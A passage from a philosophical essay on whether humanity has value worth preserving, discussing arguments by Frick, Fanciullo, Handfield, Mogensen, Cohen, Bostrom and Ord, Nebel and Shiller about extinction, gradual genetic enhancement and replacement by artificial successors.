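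A believer in humanity's value could accept this. But the limit is 549 only because we set that value at 100. If we had set it at 200, the limit would have been 599, and Frick's account of humanity's capacities gives no basis for choosing a number. Fanciullo thinks any choice would be arbitrary.

She could say instead that humanity has its special value only while total welfare is not negative. That cutoff is less arbitrary, but its effect is strange. The future with 500 bad lives scores 100 and the one with 501 scores −2, so the value that was supposed to make our extinction a distinctive loss disappears when one life goes from barely good to barely bad. Fanciullo adds that humanity's value would then affect the choice between continuing and going extinct only when good and bad lives balanced exactly, so there would be little reason to believe in it.

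Fanciullo also considers the suggestion that some of these futures are imprecisely equal to extinction, Parfit's term for something close to Chang's idea of being on a par. The future with 501 bad lives might be one of them. But the future with 1,000 bad lives is presumably worse than extinction, so the futures must become worse than extinction at some point. The only principled point he can find is the last step, when no good lives are left, and he doesn't believe that one barely good life among 999 bad ones could make so much difference.

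### Which replies work

Anyone who believes in more than one value has to make trade-offs like these. People who care about both safety and getting to work on time can't say exactly how many road deaths would justify a lower speed limit, but that is no reason to think only one of them matters. Even someone who counts only welfare has to decide how many pleasant days make up for a day of agony. This difficulty didn't show in our example because we gave every life a value of 1 or −1. The point at which one value outweighs another may also be vague, like the number of trees that makes a forest.

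Fanciullo allows that there could be a correct weight we don't know, and says he hasn't shown that the views he criticises are false. He thinks we should still be suspicious of them when a rival view has such straightforward implications. But those implications are straightforward only after somebody has measured the welfare, and doing that in a principled way may be just as hard as setting the weight. The charge of arbitrariness therefore seems to count about equally against both sides.

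The trade-off itself is harder to accept. People who count only welfare would also continue with 499 bad lives, but for the sake of 501 people whose lives are good. When the bad lives outnumber the good, the case for continuing depends on a value that need not be good for anybody. An example in Handfield's *A good exit* suggests that such values don't weigh much against harm to people. A meteorite is about to wipe out humanity and all its works. The contents of the Uffizi Gallery in Florence could survive us by some years, with nobody left to see them, but only if one person first suffers something as painful as a hard kick in the shins. Handfield finds it very hard to believe that the paintings' survival would be worth that pain.

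Humanity differs from an unseen painting because people belong to it and may be glad that they do. But their gladness is already part of their welfare, so we can't count it again as part of humanity's own value. The Uffizi example is a reason to give humanity's own value only a small weight against a balance of bad lives, though it doesn't show that this value could never outweigh that balance.

The weight also has to grow if it is to matter in a long future. If we raise the number of lives to a million and leave humanity's value at 100, the limit is 500,049 bad lives, almost exactly half. Since Frick cares about how long humanity lasts, he might let its value grow with time, for example by 10 a century. But then 1,000 barely bad lives spread over 101 centuries would score 1,010 − 1,000, or 10, which is better than extinction. The worst future in the series would become worth having only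 because its unhappy people were spread over more time.

This lends appeal to Frick's suggestion that humanity's value depends on its flourishing. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns imagines a "Hell on Earth" in which every human life is wretched, and considers two readings of Frick's suggestion. If flourishing is part of what humanity is, humanity would already have ended in this hell, even though human beings still existed. If flourishing is what gives humanity its value, humanity would still exist but would have lost that value. On either reading, humanity would have no value left to weigh against the misery.

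In mixed futures, humanity's value has to depend by degrees on how many of the lives are good. We might multiply humanity's 100 by the proportion of good lives, so that it is worth 50 when half of them are good. The limit then falls from 549 bad lives to 523. Each change from a good life to a bad one lowers humanity's value by only a tenth of a unit, so there is no sudden drop between 500 and 501 bad lives. When all the lives are bad, humanity's value is zero, whatever number we started with, which explains why the worst future is worse than extinction. We still have to accept a few futures in which bad lives outnumber good ones, but this seems tolerable.

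A person might reasonably object that nobody in the series flourishes, because even its best lives are barely worth living. If she thinks humanity has special value only when people do well, she can agree with Fanciullo about every future in the series. He could answer with a new series that mixes splendid lives with terrible ones, and the graded version would be useful there too.

His complaint that a restricted value would hardly ever matter depends on comparing humanity's future only with a future in which nobody exists. Suppose that humanity's future contains 1,000 units of welfare and that good successors would have 1,050. If humanity's own value adds 100 whenever total welfare isn't negative, its future scores 1,100, which gives us reason to prefer it to the successors' future. So humanity's value can count against replacement even if it could never justify a future in which the bad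 lives outweigh the good, and replacement is what matters most to a conservative about humanity.

Another reply is that Frick speaks of reasons to want humanity to continue rather than quantities of value to add up. According to Fanciullo, Frick suggests that if our more immediate descendants' lives weren't worth living, the reason to ensure humanity's survival would presumably be "outweighed or cancelled". Outweighing a reason is different from cancelling it. If you promise to meet a friend for lunch, an accident on the way may outweigh your reason to go, but if your friend releases you from the promise, you no longer have that reason. If bad lives cancelled the reason to ensure humanity's survival, we would not need to give that reason a number to weigh against them.

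This doesn't help much, though, because the last generation still has to decide whether to have children. We can go through the series again and ask whether they should prefer each future to extinction. The answer depends on how strong the reason is, if it can be outweighed, or on which circumstances cancel it, if it can be cancelled. By speaking of reasons, Frick avoids ranking whole outcomes, but he still has to say roughly when people should stop having children.

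Frick's sympathy for neutrality makes things harder for him than for most people who believe in humanity's value. If adding happy people is neutral while adding miserable ones is bad, then on the simplest way of counting, the good lives contribute nothing. With humanity's value set at 100, a future with b bad lives scores 100 − b, which beats extinction only if b is less than 100. Without humanity's value, a single bad life in a thousand would favour extinction. Since any realistic future will include some lives that are not worth living, on this count only humanity's value could justify going on, so Frick can't treat it as just a tie-breaker. He might avoid the simple count by appealing to greedy neutrality, but then many of these futures may be neither better nor worse than extinction.

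### Whether humanity is worth preserving

All of this assumes that humanity itself has some value. In *The Examined Life* (1989), the philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it "now would not be a special tragedy if humankind ended", because the species that did this "has lost its worthy status". Mogensen, who quotes the passage, isn't sure exactly what Nozick meant, but suggests that Nozick was denying that we should value humanity as a conservative might value the Grand Canyon or the paintings of Fra Angelico. Someone could deny that and still think that the deaths of billions of individuals would be terrible.

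A conservative can reply, it seems rightly, that particular people committed these murders, and that their victims belonged to humanity just as much as they did. But if we can't blame humanity for what some of its members did at Auschwitz, it is unclear why we should credit it with what others did in Florence. Frick can partly avoid this problem because he bases humanity's value on its capacities, not its record. However, the capacities that allow people to reason and cooperate also allow them to organise mass murder. As Mogensen puts it, we are capable of "profound evil and of callous indifference to profound evil".

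Nebel's idea of status-value offers a better answer. A man who commits a murder is still worth caring about for his own sake, and a prison doctor should treat his illness for the same reason as anyone else's. If humanity has a status like this, it needn't lose that status because of its crimes. Nebel didn't think the Nazi Party had such a status, so being a group is not enough. But the party existed to pursue its aims, and humanity has no aims of that kind. Its members have always wanted different things, and some died fighting the Nazis. This is a good reason to doubt that humanity has lost its worth, though it doesn't show that humanity had status-value in the first place.

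Mogensen worries more generally that Cohen's bias may not protect humanity when humanity needs it, because the bias protects only what is valuable on the whole. He thinks that if our future contained so much suffering that total utilitarians recommended extinction, this would be strong evidence that humanity was not valuable on the whole. A conservative who accepted this would have a reason to stop at 501 bad lives in Fanciullo's series.

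Much of the suffering might not be human. Todd May, another philosopher, has argued that we should take seriously the idea that our extinction would be desirable, because we torment so many animals and will probably continue to. Paul Taylor, who thought all living things had moral status, wrote in 1981 that the rest of the living world would probably greet our end with "a hearty 'Good riddance!'"

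Bad effects don't always reduce a thing's final value, however. A volcano that kills thousands of people may be just as magnificent afterwards. We might have good reason to stop it erupting, but that reason would weigh against its magnificence rather than show that it was never magnificent. Similarly, the suffering people cause could be a strong reason against humanity continuing without showing that humanity has no value on the whole. Factory farming is less like an eruption, though, because people choose it, and Cohen excluded unjust arrangements because injustice is part of what they are. So Mogensen's doubt is most serious if cruelty is a permanent feature of human life, and less serious if people could give up their cruel practices, as they have already given up some.

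### Conservatives and the species we destroy

Mogensen also argues that conservatism itself gives a reason against preserving humanity. Over the last 500 years, mammals, birds, amphibians and reptiles have been dying out at least as fast as species did in the five great mass extinctions, and the total losses could become comparable in as little as three hundred years. If species have final value, as people who defend the white-headed duck may think, then a conservative has good reason to see humanity as a terrible threat to what she wants to keep. Some writers on artificial intelligence fear that machines will put us in the position we have put other species in, and Mogensen finds it striking that we are already the kind of threat they fear.

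As with the white-headed duck, new species wouldn't make up for these losses to the conservative. The tropical rainforests that people now want to save arose because of the asteroid impact that caused the last mass extinction, but even they didn't bring back anything that had died.

But a species can destroy others and still have value of its own. The brown tree snake wiped out most of Guam's native forest birds after people accidentally brought it there. Conservationists want to control the snakes on Guam, but nobody concludes that the world would lose nothing if the species also disappeared from its native range. Humanity's destructiveness likewise gives conservatives a reason to restrain us, but a reason to want us gone only if restraint won't work. Unlike snakes, people can be blamed for what they do, but they can also change it. People protected Spain's white-headed ducks and stored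 the seed of the York groundsel, so a conservative can hope to keep both humanity and other species.

This seems the best answer, though it depends on what people do. If humanity were certain to destroy a million more species, the reasons to preserve those species might well outweigh the reason to preserve humanity. The conservative could reply that humanity is worth vastly more than any other species, or that existing things have a status we must respect, which forbids destroying one to save others. But respecting humanity's status would not obviously forbid people from letting it end by having no children.

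### When it would be better to stop

Handfield begins from the fact that our species will end no matter what we do. The Earth will become too hot to live on millions of years before the Sun swells and engulfs it, in about five billion years. People who escaped to other stars would eventually run out of usable energy. So we can only choose between an earlier ending and a later one.

He thinks the most important reasons to delay the end are partial, meaning that they depend on a generation's own attachments and projects. His model divides the well-being of generation i into two parts:

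wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n).

Here n is the total number of generations, pᵢ stands for private goods, which a generation produces and enjoys itself, and sᵢ(n) stands for shared goods, which it gets when later generations take up its projects. For example, a generation that builds just institutions may benefit if its descendants uphold them. Shared goods can also be negative, as they might be if those descendants committed terrible injustices.

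This can produce what Handfield calls a tragic conflict. In a made-up example, the people now alive would gain 20 in shared goods if one more generation followed them, but that generation would live in a dying world and have a well-being of −40. The present generation has a reason to continue, although the result would be worse by 20 overall. Once the new generation existed, it too could gain 20 by creating another. Each generation would therefore have a reason to pass on the misfortune of being last, and each time this would make things worse. If creating people with such bad lives also harms them, Handfield thinks it might be wrong to continue.

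He expects humanity to face this choice eventually if it lasts long enough. A few terrible centuries would not make extinction better, because many good ones might follow, so he doesn't think the threat of climate change or nuclear war already makes an early end desirable. But when all future lives are almost certain to be wretched, impartial reasons, which don't depend on anyone's own projects, will favour ending the species. He fears that people will be too attached to their projects to notice.

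Handfield also denies that it is good in itself for a species to last longer. He compares a population the size of New York's that soon dies out with one the size of Swindon's that lasts far longer, and he sees no reason to prefer either. His example is much like Frick's comparison of a crowded century with a long history, so not everyone shares the preference that Frick relies on.

Handfield neither defends nor criticises Cohen's conservatism. He grants that it might give a further reason to delay extinction, but doesn't think this reason should get much stronger over time. The reasons to end the species will get much stronger as conditions worsen, so they will eventually outweigh the conservative reason.

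He is probably right about the distant future, and a conservative can agree. If humanity's value depends on its flourishing, her reason to preserve it weakens as flourishing becomes impossible. She could regret the end of humanity and still think that people should stop having children.

Handfield's claim that the most important reasons are partial is less convincing for people living now. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that adding enough good lives makes the world better. If so, millions of years of such lives would be an impartial reason to continue, and it could easily outweigh one generation's interest in its own projects. The claim is more plausible if adding people is neutral, or if the end is already near. Even then, it would be true only if humanity's own value gives us no comparable impartial reason, which he doesn't argue.

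The partial reasons might not require human beings to continue in any case, since a historian who wants readers could find them among good successors. But Handfield thinks we would gain nothing if unrelated aliens happened to produce the achievements we had hoped for from our descendants, because shared goods depend on a real connection between generations. This connection is cultural and need not be biological, so the successors would have to have learned their history from us.

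## Enhanced descendants: gradual change in humanity

Our descendants could learn our history from us and still become very unlike us. Suppose parents can safely alter their children's genes, and nearly all choose to make small changes in each generation. The first children have slightly better memories than their parents. Later ones live longer, sleep less and are hardly ever jealous. Each generation brings up the next and is proud of how it turns out. After a hundred generations, or about three thousand years, people live for four centuries, could not have children with anyone alive today, and neither fall in love nor grieve as we do. Nobody has died early, and no parents ever had a child who seemed to be another kind of being.

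A conservative may feel that humanity disappeared at some point during generations of gradual enhancement. She then has to say what was lost, when, and whether any generation had a reason to stop enhancing.

### Cohen on envy and artificial flesh

Cohen imagined a man much of whose body is already artificial. The man looks over the parts that are still flesh, including some of his brain, and replaces the defective ones with perfect artificial substitutes. Cohen called this "surely a ghastly scenario". He also wondered about a genetic change that would eliminate envy. He said he would not want to lose all our bad features, partly because they belong to the "package" that makes human beings the creatures we cherish.

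Pugh and colleagues find two arguments in these remarks. One, which appeals to particular value, is that human nature is valuable and already exists, so we have reason to keep it even if we could have a better one. This avoids a standard problem for opponents of enhancement, who have to explain why features that evolution happened to produce should be specially valuable. Cohen can admit that these features are an accident, because on this argument we would have had reason to preserve a different nature if we had evolved one.

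The argument applies only to things that already exist, though, and future people don't exist yet. Pugh and colleagues point out that unless we can make sense of humanity itself as an existing thing, the argument covers only the changes we make to ourselves. It would then cover none of the changes in the hundred-generation case, since each is made to a child not yet born.

The other argument is that humanity has personal value for us because human beings "are us". A person may cherish his own flaws, which gives governments a reason not to remove them by force. But this reason doesn't apply to someone who wants to be rid of his envy, or to an unborn child, who has no flaws to cherish yet. Pugh and colleagues therefore suggest a collective version, in which we cherish human nature, including its faults, because it comes from our shared biological history.

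They don't think either argument supports a general objection to enhancement. Cohen held that justice always overrides the conservative bias. He was also a luck egalitarian, and being born with less talent is bad luck, so he seems committed to supporting quite strong genetic enhancement for the least talented. Survival might override the bias too. If people with our present tempers are likely to destroy the species, we may have to improve our tempers to preserve anything human.

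Some enhancements conserve existing value. Pugh and colleagues imagine Edward, whose father died at 72 full of regrets, taking drugs that give him thirty more years without ageing. The drugs preserve an existing person and abilities he would otherwise lose. In another example, Charles takes pills for his pathological envy because it is wrecking his marriage, which he values much more than the envy. Danaher, in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, goes further and argues that we may need biomedical enhancement to maintain the values we live by now.

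Charles's wife can hope that he will change without being disloyal, but she would be disloyal if she left him for a less envious man. Pugh and colleagues conclude that improving a thing can express loyalty to it, while replacing it often doesn't. This helps to explain why the hundred generations are puzzling, because each step looks like an improvement but the whole series looks like a replacement.

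### When a slow change is still a break

Pugh and colleagues call a change "organic" if it respects the value that already exists. Roughly, this means keeping some continuity in form and function and not breaking our sense of a shared heritage. All Souls College remained the same college when it acquired electricity and its fellows went from quills to typewriters to computers, but turning its chapel into a gym would not be an organic change. Pugh and colleagues admit that the idea is hard to make precise.

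The speed of a change isn't all that matters. Electricians could wire the college in a week without harming its character, but a glass tower in the main quad would spoil it even if it were built slowly. The man with the artificial body also changes gradually, and Cohen still found him ghastly. Pugh and colleagues suspect that synthetic parts make a change less organic, so a conservative might have some reason to prefer a pill that adjusts the brain's own chemistry, even if an implant would do more good.

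Pugh and colleagues think the conservative bias is most useful against radical changes. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has suggested that we could ensure that all newborn children were girls, and that this might count as an enhancement. Pugh and colleagues reply that this would be a fundamental break in the human form of life, and that a conservative could reject it even if the outcome would be better.

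It is less clear what they should say about the hundred generations. The tower example suggests comparing the end of a change with its beginning, in which case the series looks like a break. But they also mention how much cleverer we are than our early ancestors, and think this change was neither wrong nor regrettable. If we compared ourselves directly with those ancestors, the difference might be as great as any in the series. So perhaps we should compare each generation only with its neighbours, and then the series contains no break.

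### Partiality to our own kind

Kahane, Pugh and Savulescu (2016), in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, try to strengthen the thought that human beings "are us". An obvious worry is that preferring our own species resembles racism, which is why Peter Singer calls it "speciesism". Bernard Williams thought the two were different. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we rush to help for that reason alone, whereas racists have usually felt they had to give some further justification for their preferences.

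Kahane and colleagues find this unconvincing, because a racist could also claim that his preference needs no justification. They also argue that we would feel much less urgency if the people in the building were permanently unconscious, though those people would be just as human. We seem to be moved by the presence of persons, meaning beings with capacities such as self-consciousness and autonomy.

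They look instead to Thomas Hurka's account of why we may favour our fellow citizens. Hurka thinks reasonable partiality depends on a shared history and on the good that this history has produced. A former SS soldier shares a history with his comrades, but an evil one. A perfect clone of your wife would have all her good qualities but no shared history with you. Human beings share a history in which they developed the capacities that make them persons and produced science, art and a great deal of happiness. If the good in that history outweighs the evil, we may be partial to humanity somewhat as we are to our country.

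This partiality is fairly weak. If you could save either a human being or a benevolent extraterrestrial from a fire, Kahane and colleagues think it would be permissible to choose the human, but here partiality only breaks a tie between two persons who matter equally. It may count for more when we decide what sort of beings to create, since nobody is harmed by never existing. They therefore think it can justify refusing to turn our children into "posthumans", but can hardly ever justify objecting to enhancements that keep people within the normal human range.

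It also does not count against every radical change. They compare humanity to a person on Parfit's theory of identity, which requires only an overlapping chain of connections. An old man may remember nothing of his boyhood, but he remembers being forty, and at forty he remembered being a boy. Suppose each of a hundred generations keeps 95 per cent of the features it inherits and replaces the rest at random. The twentieth generation will have about 36 per cent of our features and the hundredth less than 1 per cent, even though each generation differs from its parents in only 5 per cent of its features.

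If partiality requires only an unbroken chain, then our altered descendants are part of our history just as we are part of our early ancestors' history. Partiality would then give us reason to resist a sudden change, but not a gradual one with the same result.

### Mugs, chocolate and the reversal test

Perhaps the remaining reluctance is just the status quo bias that Adelstein suspects in *Against Conservatism About Value*. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord 2006) describes an experiment by the economist Jack Knetsch that seems to show this bias. Two groups of students filled in a short questionnaire. One group received decorated mugs as payment, and the other received large bars of Swiss chocolate. Everyone could then trade by holding up a card. Since the rewards had nothing to do with what each student liked, about half of the students should have received the one they liked less, but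 about 90 per cent kept what they had.

Bostrom and Ord allow that the students may have quickly become fond of their gifts, which need not be irrational. Fondness is a less plausible explanation for the results of a survey of Californian electricity customers. One group was used to a reliable supply and the other to a cheaper, less reliable one. In the first group, 60.2 per cent preferred the service they had and 5.7 per cent preferred the other group's. In the second, 58.3 per cent preferred the less reliable service they had and 5.8 per cent preferred the reliable one.

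Bostrom and Ord propose a reversal test to detect the bias in ethics. When someone thinks it would be bad to increase a quantity, we ask whether it would be good to reduce it. Suppose a critic says that raising average intelligence from 100 to 101 would make society worse, perhaps because people would be more competitive or invent deadlier weapons. She will probably also say that lowering it to 99 would make society worse. She must then think that the current average is better than the levels just above and below it. Few levels of a widely varying quantity are like this, so she needs to explain why the current one is.

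She could try several explanations. Evolution shaped our intelligence for a life without reading or arithmetic, when the extra food a bigger brain needed was hard to find, so it may not have found the best level of intelligence even if it found the best ratio of heart to body. Changing school curricula to suit cleverer children would be expensive, but we would pay only once and the benefits would be permanent. The results are uncertain, but they could be better than we expect. A tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as intelligent as we are could hardly have foreseen literature or music.

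Their double reversal test combines these considerations in one story. A chemical that causes mild brain damage gets into the water and can't be removed. Doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage, and surely people should take it. Years later the chemical begins to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than people have ever been. Adding more of the chemical to prevent this would be absurd. If we should welcome the increase then, it is hard to see why we shouldn't have welcomed the therapy before the water was contaminated.

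Bostrom and Ord mention in a note that we could repeat this story, with a new poison, therapy and recovery each time, until people were far more intelligent than they are today. They ask at which point it would have been better to leave the damage untreated or to prevent the recovery. Choosing a point is very difficult, and our hundred generations are much the same series without the poison.

### How far conservatism answers the test

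Nebel argued in 2015 that conservatism can make some of these preferences rational. If our present way of life is valuable, a large change in either direction might destroy it, so someone could oppose both without believing that our present state is optimal. Similarly, a man can refuse to exchange his wife for anyone else without thinking she is the best woman in the world. Nebel's own example is Job, whose children die and to whom God later gives ten more. Even if the new children are just as good, Job has reason to wish he had kept the old ones, and it would be strange to call this a bias he should correct.

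Nebel doesn't defend every attachment to the status quo. If a genie offered to switch Britain to driving on the right with no accidents, confusion or expense, the existing practice would hardly be a reason to refuse. This fits conservatism, because driving on the left isn't valuable for its own sake. Cohen thought the reversal test didn't apply to his view, since the test concerns how good consequences are and he wasn't trying to maximise good consequences. Nebel disagrees, because preserving valuable things may itself make an outcome better in one respect.

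He calls his reply a "partial" rescue because the benefits of greater intelligence could still outweigh the reason to keep what we have. The reply also seems partial because it works best against large changes, where the reversal test is weakest. The test is most powerful when the change is small, and raising average intelligence from 100 to 101 would not destroy our way of life. Bostrom and Ord concede that the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because it is less surprising that the best level lies somewhere in a wide range.

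The poison story also limits how much weight the reason can have for small changes. Suppose people could keep their intelligence exactly where it was by taking a harmless pill instead of more poison. Cohen's conservative must sometimes intervene to preserve things, so she seems to have some reason to recommend the pill, yet hardly anyone would feel a need to take it. She can say that nothing valuable is at stake in such a small increase, but then she has no objection to the first generation of altered children, or perhaps to any particular later generation.

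Nebel's reply also depends on conservatism being true. Our reluctance to exchange statues and colleges is part of the evidence for conservatism, but the behavior of the students with the mugs suggests that we would be reluctant even without a reason, so this evidence is weaker, though not worthless. On reflection, few students would insist that they owed it to the mug to keep it, whereas Job's regret survives reflection. Our attachment to humanity probably falls somewhere between the two. Many people would still want humanity to last after learning about status quo bias, but they might care less about keeping each of its present features.

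### When humanity would have ended

*Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* discusses the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who separates the metaphysical question of whether someone persists from the question of what makes their continued existence valuable. The same distinction is useful for humanity. Our descendants might count as human by some biological standard but lack whatever made humanity worth preserving, or they might retain it without meeting that standard.

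In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns describes a virus that spreads worldwide and removes people's ability to reason. They remain *Homo sapiens* but can no longer use complex language, make art or discover anything. She thinks that if we are inclined to say humanity has not survived, we can't be using "humanity" to mean only the species. The same loss could happen slowly if human beings evolved to be very numerous and unintelligent. Her example of the last man and woman supports the same conclusion.

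Finneron-Burns proposes that humanity consists of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. The last three explain why humanity ends in both of her cases. Including bodies is harder to justify, because it requires explaining why they matter apart from what people do with them. She borrows another idea from Williams, that something can matter to us without mattering from the point of view of the universe. We feel a kinship with our own kind, which may be enough to justify including bodies.

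Her definition is hard to apply to the hundred generations. Biologists use "human" for the whole genus *Homo*, but she limits it to *Homo sapiens* because the other species are extinct. If our descendants became a new species of *Homo*, humanity would have ended by her definition, even if they were flourishing. Yet she presumes that most scholars who study threats to humanity's survival would see nothing particularly bad in this. Kinship doesn't settle the matter either, because we might feel none for the last generation even though each generation would feel it for its own children.

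Suppose that from about the fortieth generation in the series, people could no longer have had children with unaltered human beings. Around the seventieth, they find the old books so alien that they stop teaching them, and soon nobody knows that anyone lived before the sixtieth. These later generations are like Frick's separate generations, except that the break happens only once. Throughout the series, people reason, make art and treat each other at least as well as we do.

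| What the conservative values | The altered generations | The virus | Generations that know nothing of one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| The species | Humanity ends around the fortieth | Humanity survives | Humanity survives |
| Its capacities | Humanity survives | Humanity ends | Humanity mostly survives, without a sense of history |
| Its history | Humanity ends soon after the seventieth | Humanity ends, if nobody can pass anything on | Humanity ends |

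Each of these verdicts has complications. If a species is more like a family, as Hull thought, a line that changes without branching might remain the same species throughout. A conservative who values our capacities may include the capacity to fall in love, and so think that part of humanity has gone, however good the later art is. One who values our history could reasonably wonder whether forgetting the past breaks continuity if each generation still brought up the next. The shrine at Ise survived a long interruption, but only because people still had its records and knew what they were restoring.

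The three conservatives would also want different things from people living now. The one who values history could be content with good libraries and teachers. The one who values capacities might allow almost any change that left reason and art intact. The one who values the species needs only some people to decline the treatment. If a few million families kept having unaltered children, the species would survive however much everyone else changed.

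If nobody declines, the case against each step depends on how the loss is spread over the series. Suppose the end of humanity as we know it counts as a loss of 100, and the enhancements bring benefits worth 60. A conservative would refuse to make the whole change at once. If the loss and benefits are spread equally over the hundred steps, each step brings a loss of 1 and a gain of 0.6, so she should refuse even the first. But if small changes destroy nothing, as the wiring of All Souls suggests, she should accept every step except the one that brings the whole loss. There may be no such step, because kinds of being rarely have sharp boundaries, and even if there were, the parents who reached it would not be able to recognize it.

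Later conservatives wouldn't necessarily regret the change either. Cohen's principle gives the fiftieth generation reason to preserve its own nature, so it would resist turning its children back into people like us for the same reason we might resist turning our children into people like them. A conservative who wants our kind of humanity to last therefore can't leave the decision to later generations, and would have to persuade people while they still share enough of our nature to want to keep it.

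## Artificial successors: replacement by equally good beings

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that within a century we may have to choose between human children and some other kind of being, and that we should choose the other kind. No parent faced that choice in the hundred generations of enhancement. People would have fewer children, or none, and would use the land, energy and effort they saved to make artificial beings with better lives than ours. This closely resembles the exchange of statues, with humanity as the old statue.

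### The argument for stepping aside

Shiller takes two things for granted. One is that people will be able to build artificial minds like ours in every way that matters morally, so that these beings could fall in love, feel joy and write novels about self-doubt. The other is that it will be fairly easy to leave out our faults. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors to survive, whether or not they made anyone happy, and it left us with bodies that decay and a tendency to be cruel to one another. From there the argument goes roughly like this:

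1. It is wrong to benefit ourselves at a far greater cost to future generations, even if our choice also changes who will live in those generations.
2. If that is wrong, then we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when this costs us comparatively little, again even if our choice changes who will live.
3. Artificial beings could have much better lives than human beings, and would use resources more efficiently.
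4. People now alive would lose comparatively little if humanity stopped reproducing and made artificial beings instead.
5. So we should replace ourselves.

Climate change illustrates the first step. If we keep burning coal for our own gain, the people who suffer from it in two hundred years will mostly owe their existence to that policy, because under another policy different people would have met and had children. They can't complain that we made them worse off than they would otherwise have been, but most of us still think we would be acting wrongly.

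Someone could accept this and reject the second step because they think lowering people's well-being is worse than failing to raise it. But a choice that affects who will exist is a choice between one group of people at one level of well-being and a different group at another, so it doesn't raise or lower any particular person's well-being. Shiller infers that a rule against choosing the lower level is also a rule in favour of choosing the higher one. He adds that most policies with large effects on the far future will do some harm, so if benefits didn't count, hardly any of them would be permissible.

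A conservative might answer that we should compare both options with what would happen if we left things alone. In a note, Shiller doubts that we can identify what that would be when the future depends so heavily on what we choose. That seems hasty here, since people will go on having children unless they decide to stop. But even if we know which future is the default, we still need a reason to favour it, and that reason has to come from conservatism about value.

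Shiller's conclusion is milder than it sounds. He calls replacement the "good and decent thing" for our species to do, but doesn't claim that refusing would be wrong. He doesn't want anyone to commit suicide or to lose the right to have natural children. The last human beings needn't be lonely, because they would have their artificial children. He also allows readers to treat the argument as a reason to reject one of his assumptions, and many will reject the claim about artificial minds. But if the successors felt nothing, humanity would in effect go extinct without successors, and there would be plenty of reasons besides conservatism to prevent that. To test conservatism, we have to suppose that the successors are conscious and that their lives go at least as well as ours.

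Shiller considers three objections. The first is that struggle and imperfection give human lives their depth. He replies that designers could include whatever amount of imperfection is best, and that our current amount of misery is unlikely to be the right one. The second is that we could improve human beings instead of replacing them. He thinks building good lives from scratch is probably easier than repairing an old design, and adds that human bodies would still need a lot of food and space. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity, as pandas and blue whales do. He replies that artificial beings could be far more varied than people are, and that we could also keep a token number of humans in small communities.

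Each objection appeals to something valuable that humanity has and its successors might lack, and Shiller answers each by describing successors who have more of it. He then asks what else about us might be irreplaceable and finds only our naturalness, which he thinks it would be ad hoc to prize so highly. A conservative can agree that there is nothing else, because her claim is that humanity is a valuable thing that already exists, not that it has a kind of value no other beings could have. Her claim would remain true however well the successors were designed.

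### Humanity's claim and the successors' claim

Before anyone has built a successor, existential conservatism favors preserving humanity over replacing it. Humanity already exists and, if Frick is right, has final value. The successors are merely possible, so the conservative reason for preservation applies only to humanity.

The case becomes less simple once the successors exist. Suppose people build the first million artificial beings, who form communities, write books and become fond of each other. These beings are valuable too, so existential conservatism now favours keeping both kinds. We would have a reason not to let the artificial beings die out, even if slightly happier human beings could use their resources. But the principle doesn't settle how to divide the planet between the two. If humanity had already gone and the successors found a store of frozen human embryos, it would even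 give them a reason not to let humans replace them, just as it favoured Averroes's book over Aristotle's.

The conservative therefore has a stronger case against starting the replacement than against finishing it. But her case against starting may be no stronger if companies will build these beings whatever she does, because the principle then already protects them.

On Scheffler's attitudinal view, we have reason to preserve humanity because we value it. Shiller grants that we have "an understandable attachment to our own species", but he doesn't think anyone can find a weighty justification for it. Scheffler could reply that if a thing is worth valuing, our attachment to it gives us reasons without further justification. Shiller's argument gives us no reason to think humanity isn't worth valuing, just as the fact that a person could have made better friends is no reason to think the ones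 he has aren't worth having.

But this reason would last only as long as the attachment. Children who grew up with artificial brothers and sisters might love both kinds equally, and might think of humanity's end much as people now think of the end of a surname. Attitudinal conservatism would then give them little reason to continue the human line. The designers could also make the successors love humanity. The successors would then have a reason to preserve us, and the more they loved us, the more they would regret the plan to replace us.

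Object-affecting conservatism is concerned with what would be good or bad for those involved. A peaceful replacement harms no existing person, and human beings who never exist aren't worse off for it. The successors don't gain by coming into existence either, if Nebel is right that concern for the good of valuable things "gives us no reason to bring more of such things into existence". Shiller's claim that replacement would greatly benefit future generations is then misleading, because nobody in those generations would receive a benefit. He could say instead that a world with better lives is simply a better world. He could add that without some reason of this kind it is hard to explain what is wrong with ruining the climate. Nebel's principle is compatible with such a reason, so the conservative still needs a reason against replacement. On this view, she has one only if ending humanity would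 be bad for humanity itself.

At the end of *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns suggests that what is good for humanity can conflict with what is good for individual people. To avoid a climate catastrophe, for example, people might have to give up so much meat, travel and machinery that they would be worse off, though humanity would last longer. This shows that how long humanity exists is distinct from people's well-being, but we can accept that without thinking that a longer existence is good *for* humanity.

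A cleaner test would change humanity while leaving everyone's well-being the same. Suppose all records from before 1900 vanished overnight and everyone forgot their contents, but people were exactly as happy the next day. It seems natural to say that the loss would be bad for humanity, much as Nebel says that breaking a promise is bad for a friendship. A sceptic could reply that the loss would be bad without being bad for anything. That reply is hard to refute, so the case gives only modest support to the idea that humanity has a good of its own.

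Even if humanity has such a good, a peaceful ending might not damage it much. Nebel thinks a friendship is better if it lasts longer. Yet if two friends move to different countries and contentedly let their friendship lapse, few people would think they had seriously wronged it. Shiller seems to go further and regard bringing up better beings as a fitting end for us, since he says we need only "have the grace to step out of the way". If that is a fitting end, continuing might benefit humanity no more than playing on after a song is over benefits a performance. But a composer decides where a song ends, and nobody has decided where humanity should end. If lasting longer is good for humanity at all, it is hard to see why that would change just when better beings appear.

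### Whether the reason is only ours

Shiller compares our attachment to humanity with biases in favour of our own race or sex. In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams argues that this comparison is unfair. He says that people who put human beings first may mean only that human beings matter more *to us*, an idea that Finneron-Burns borrowed from him. Critics of speciesism often suppose that such people must believe human beings matter more in the scheme of things, but Williams denies that there is any such scheme.

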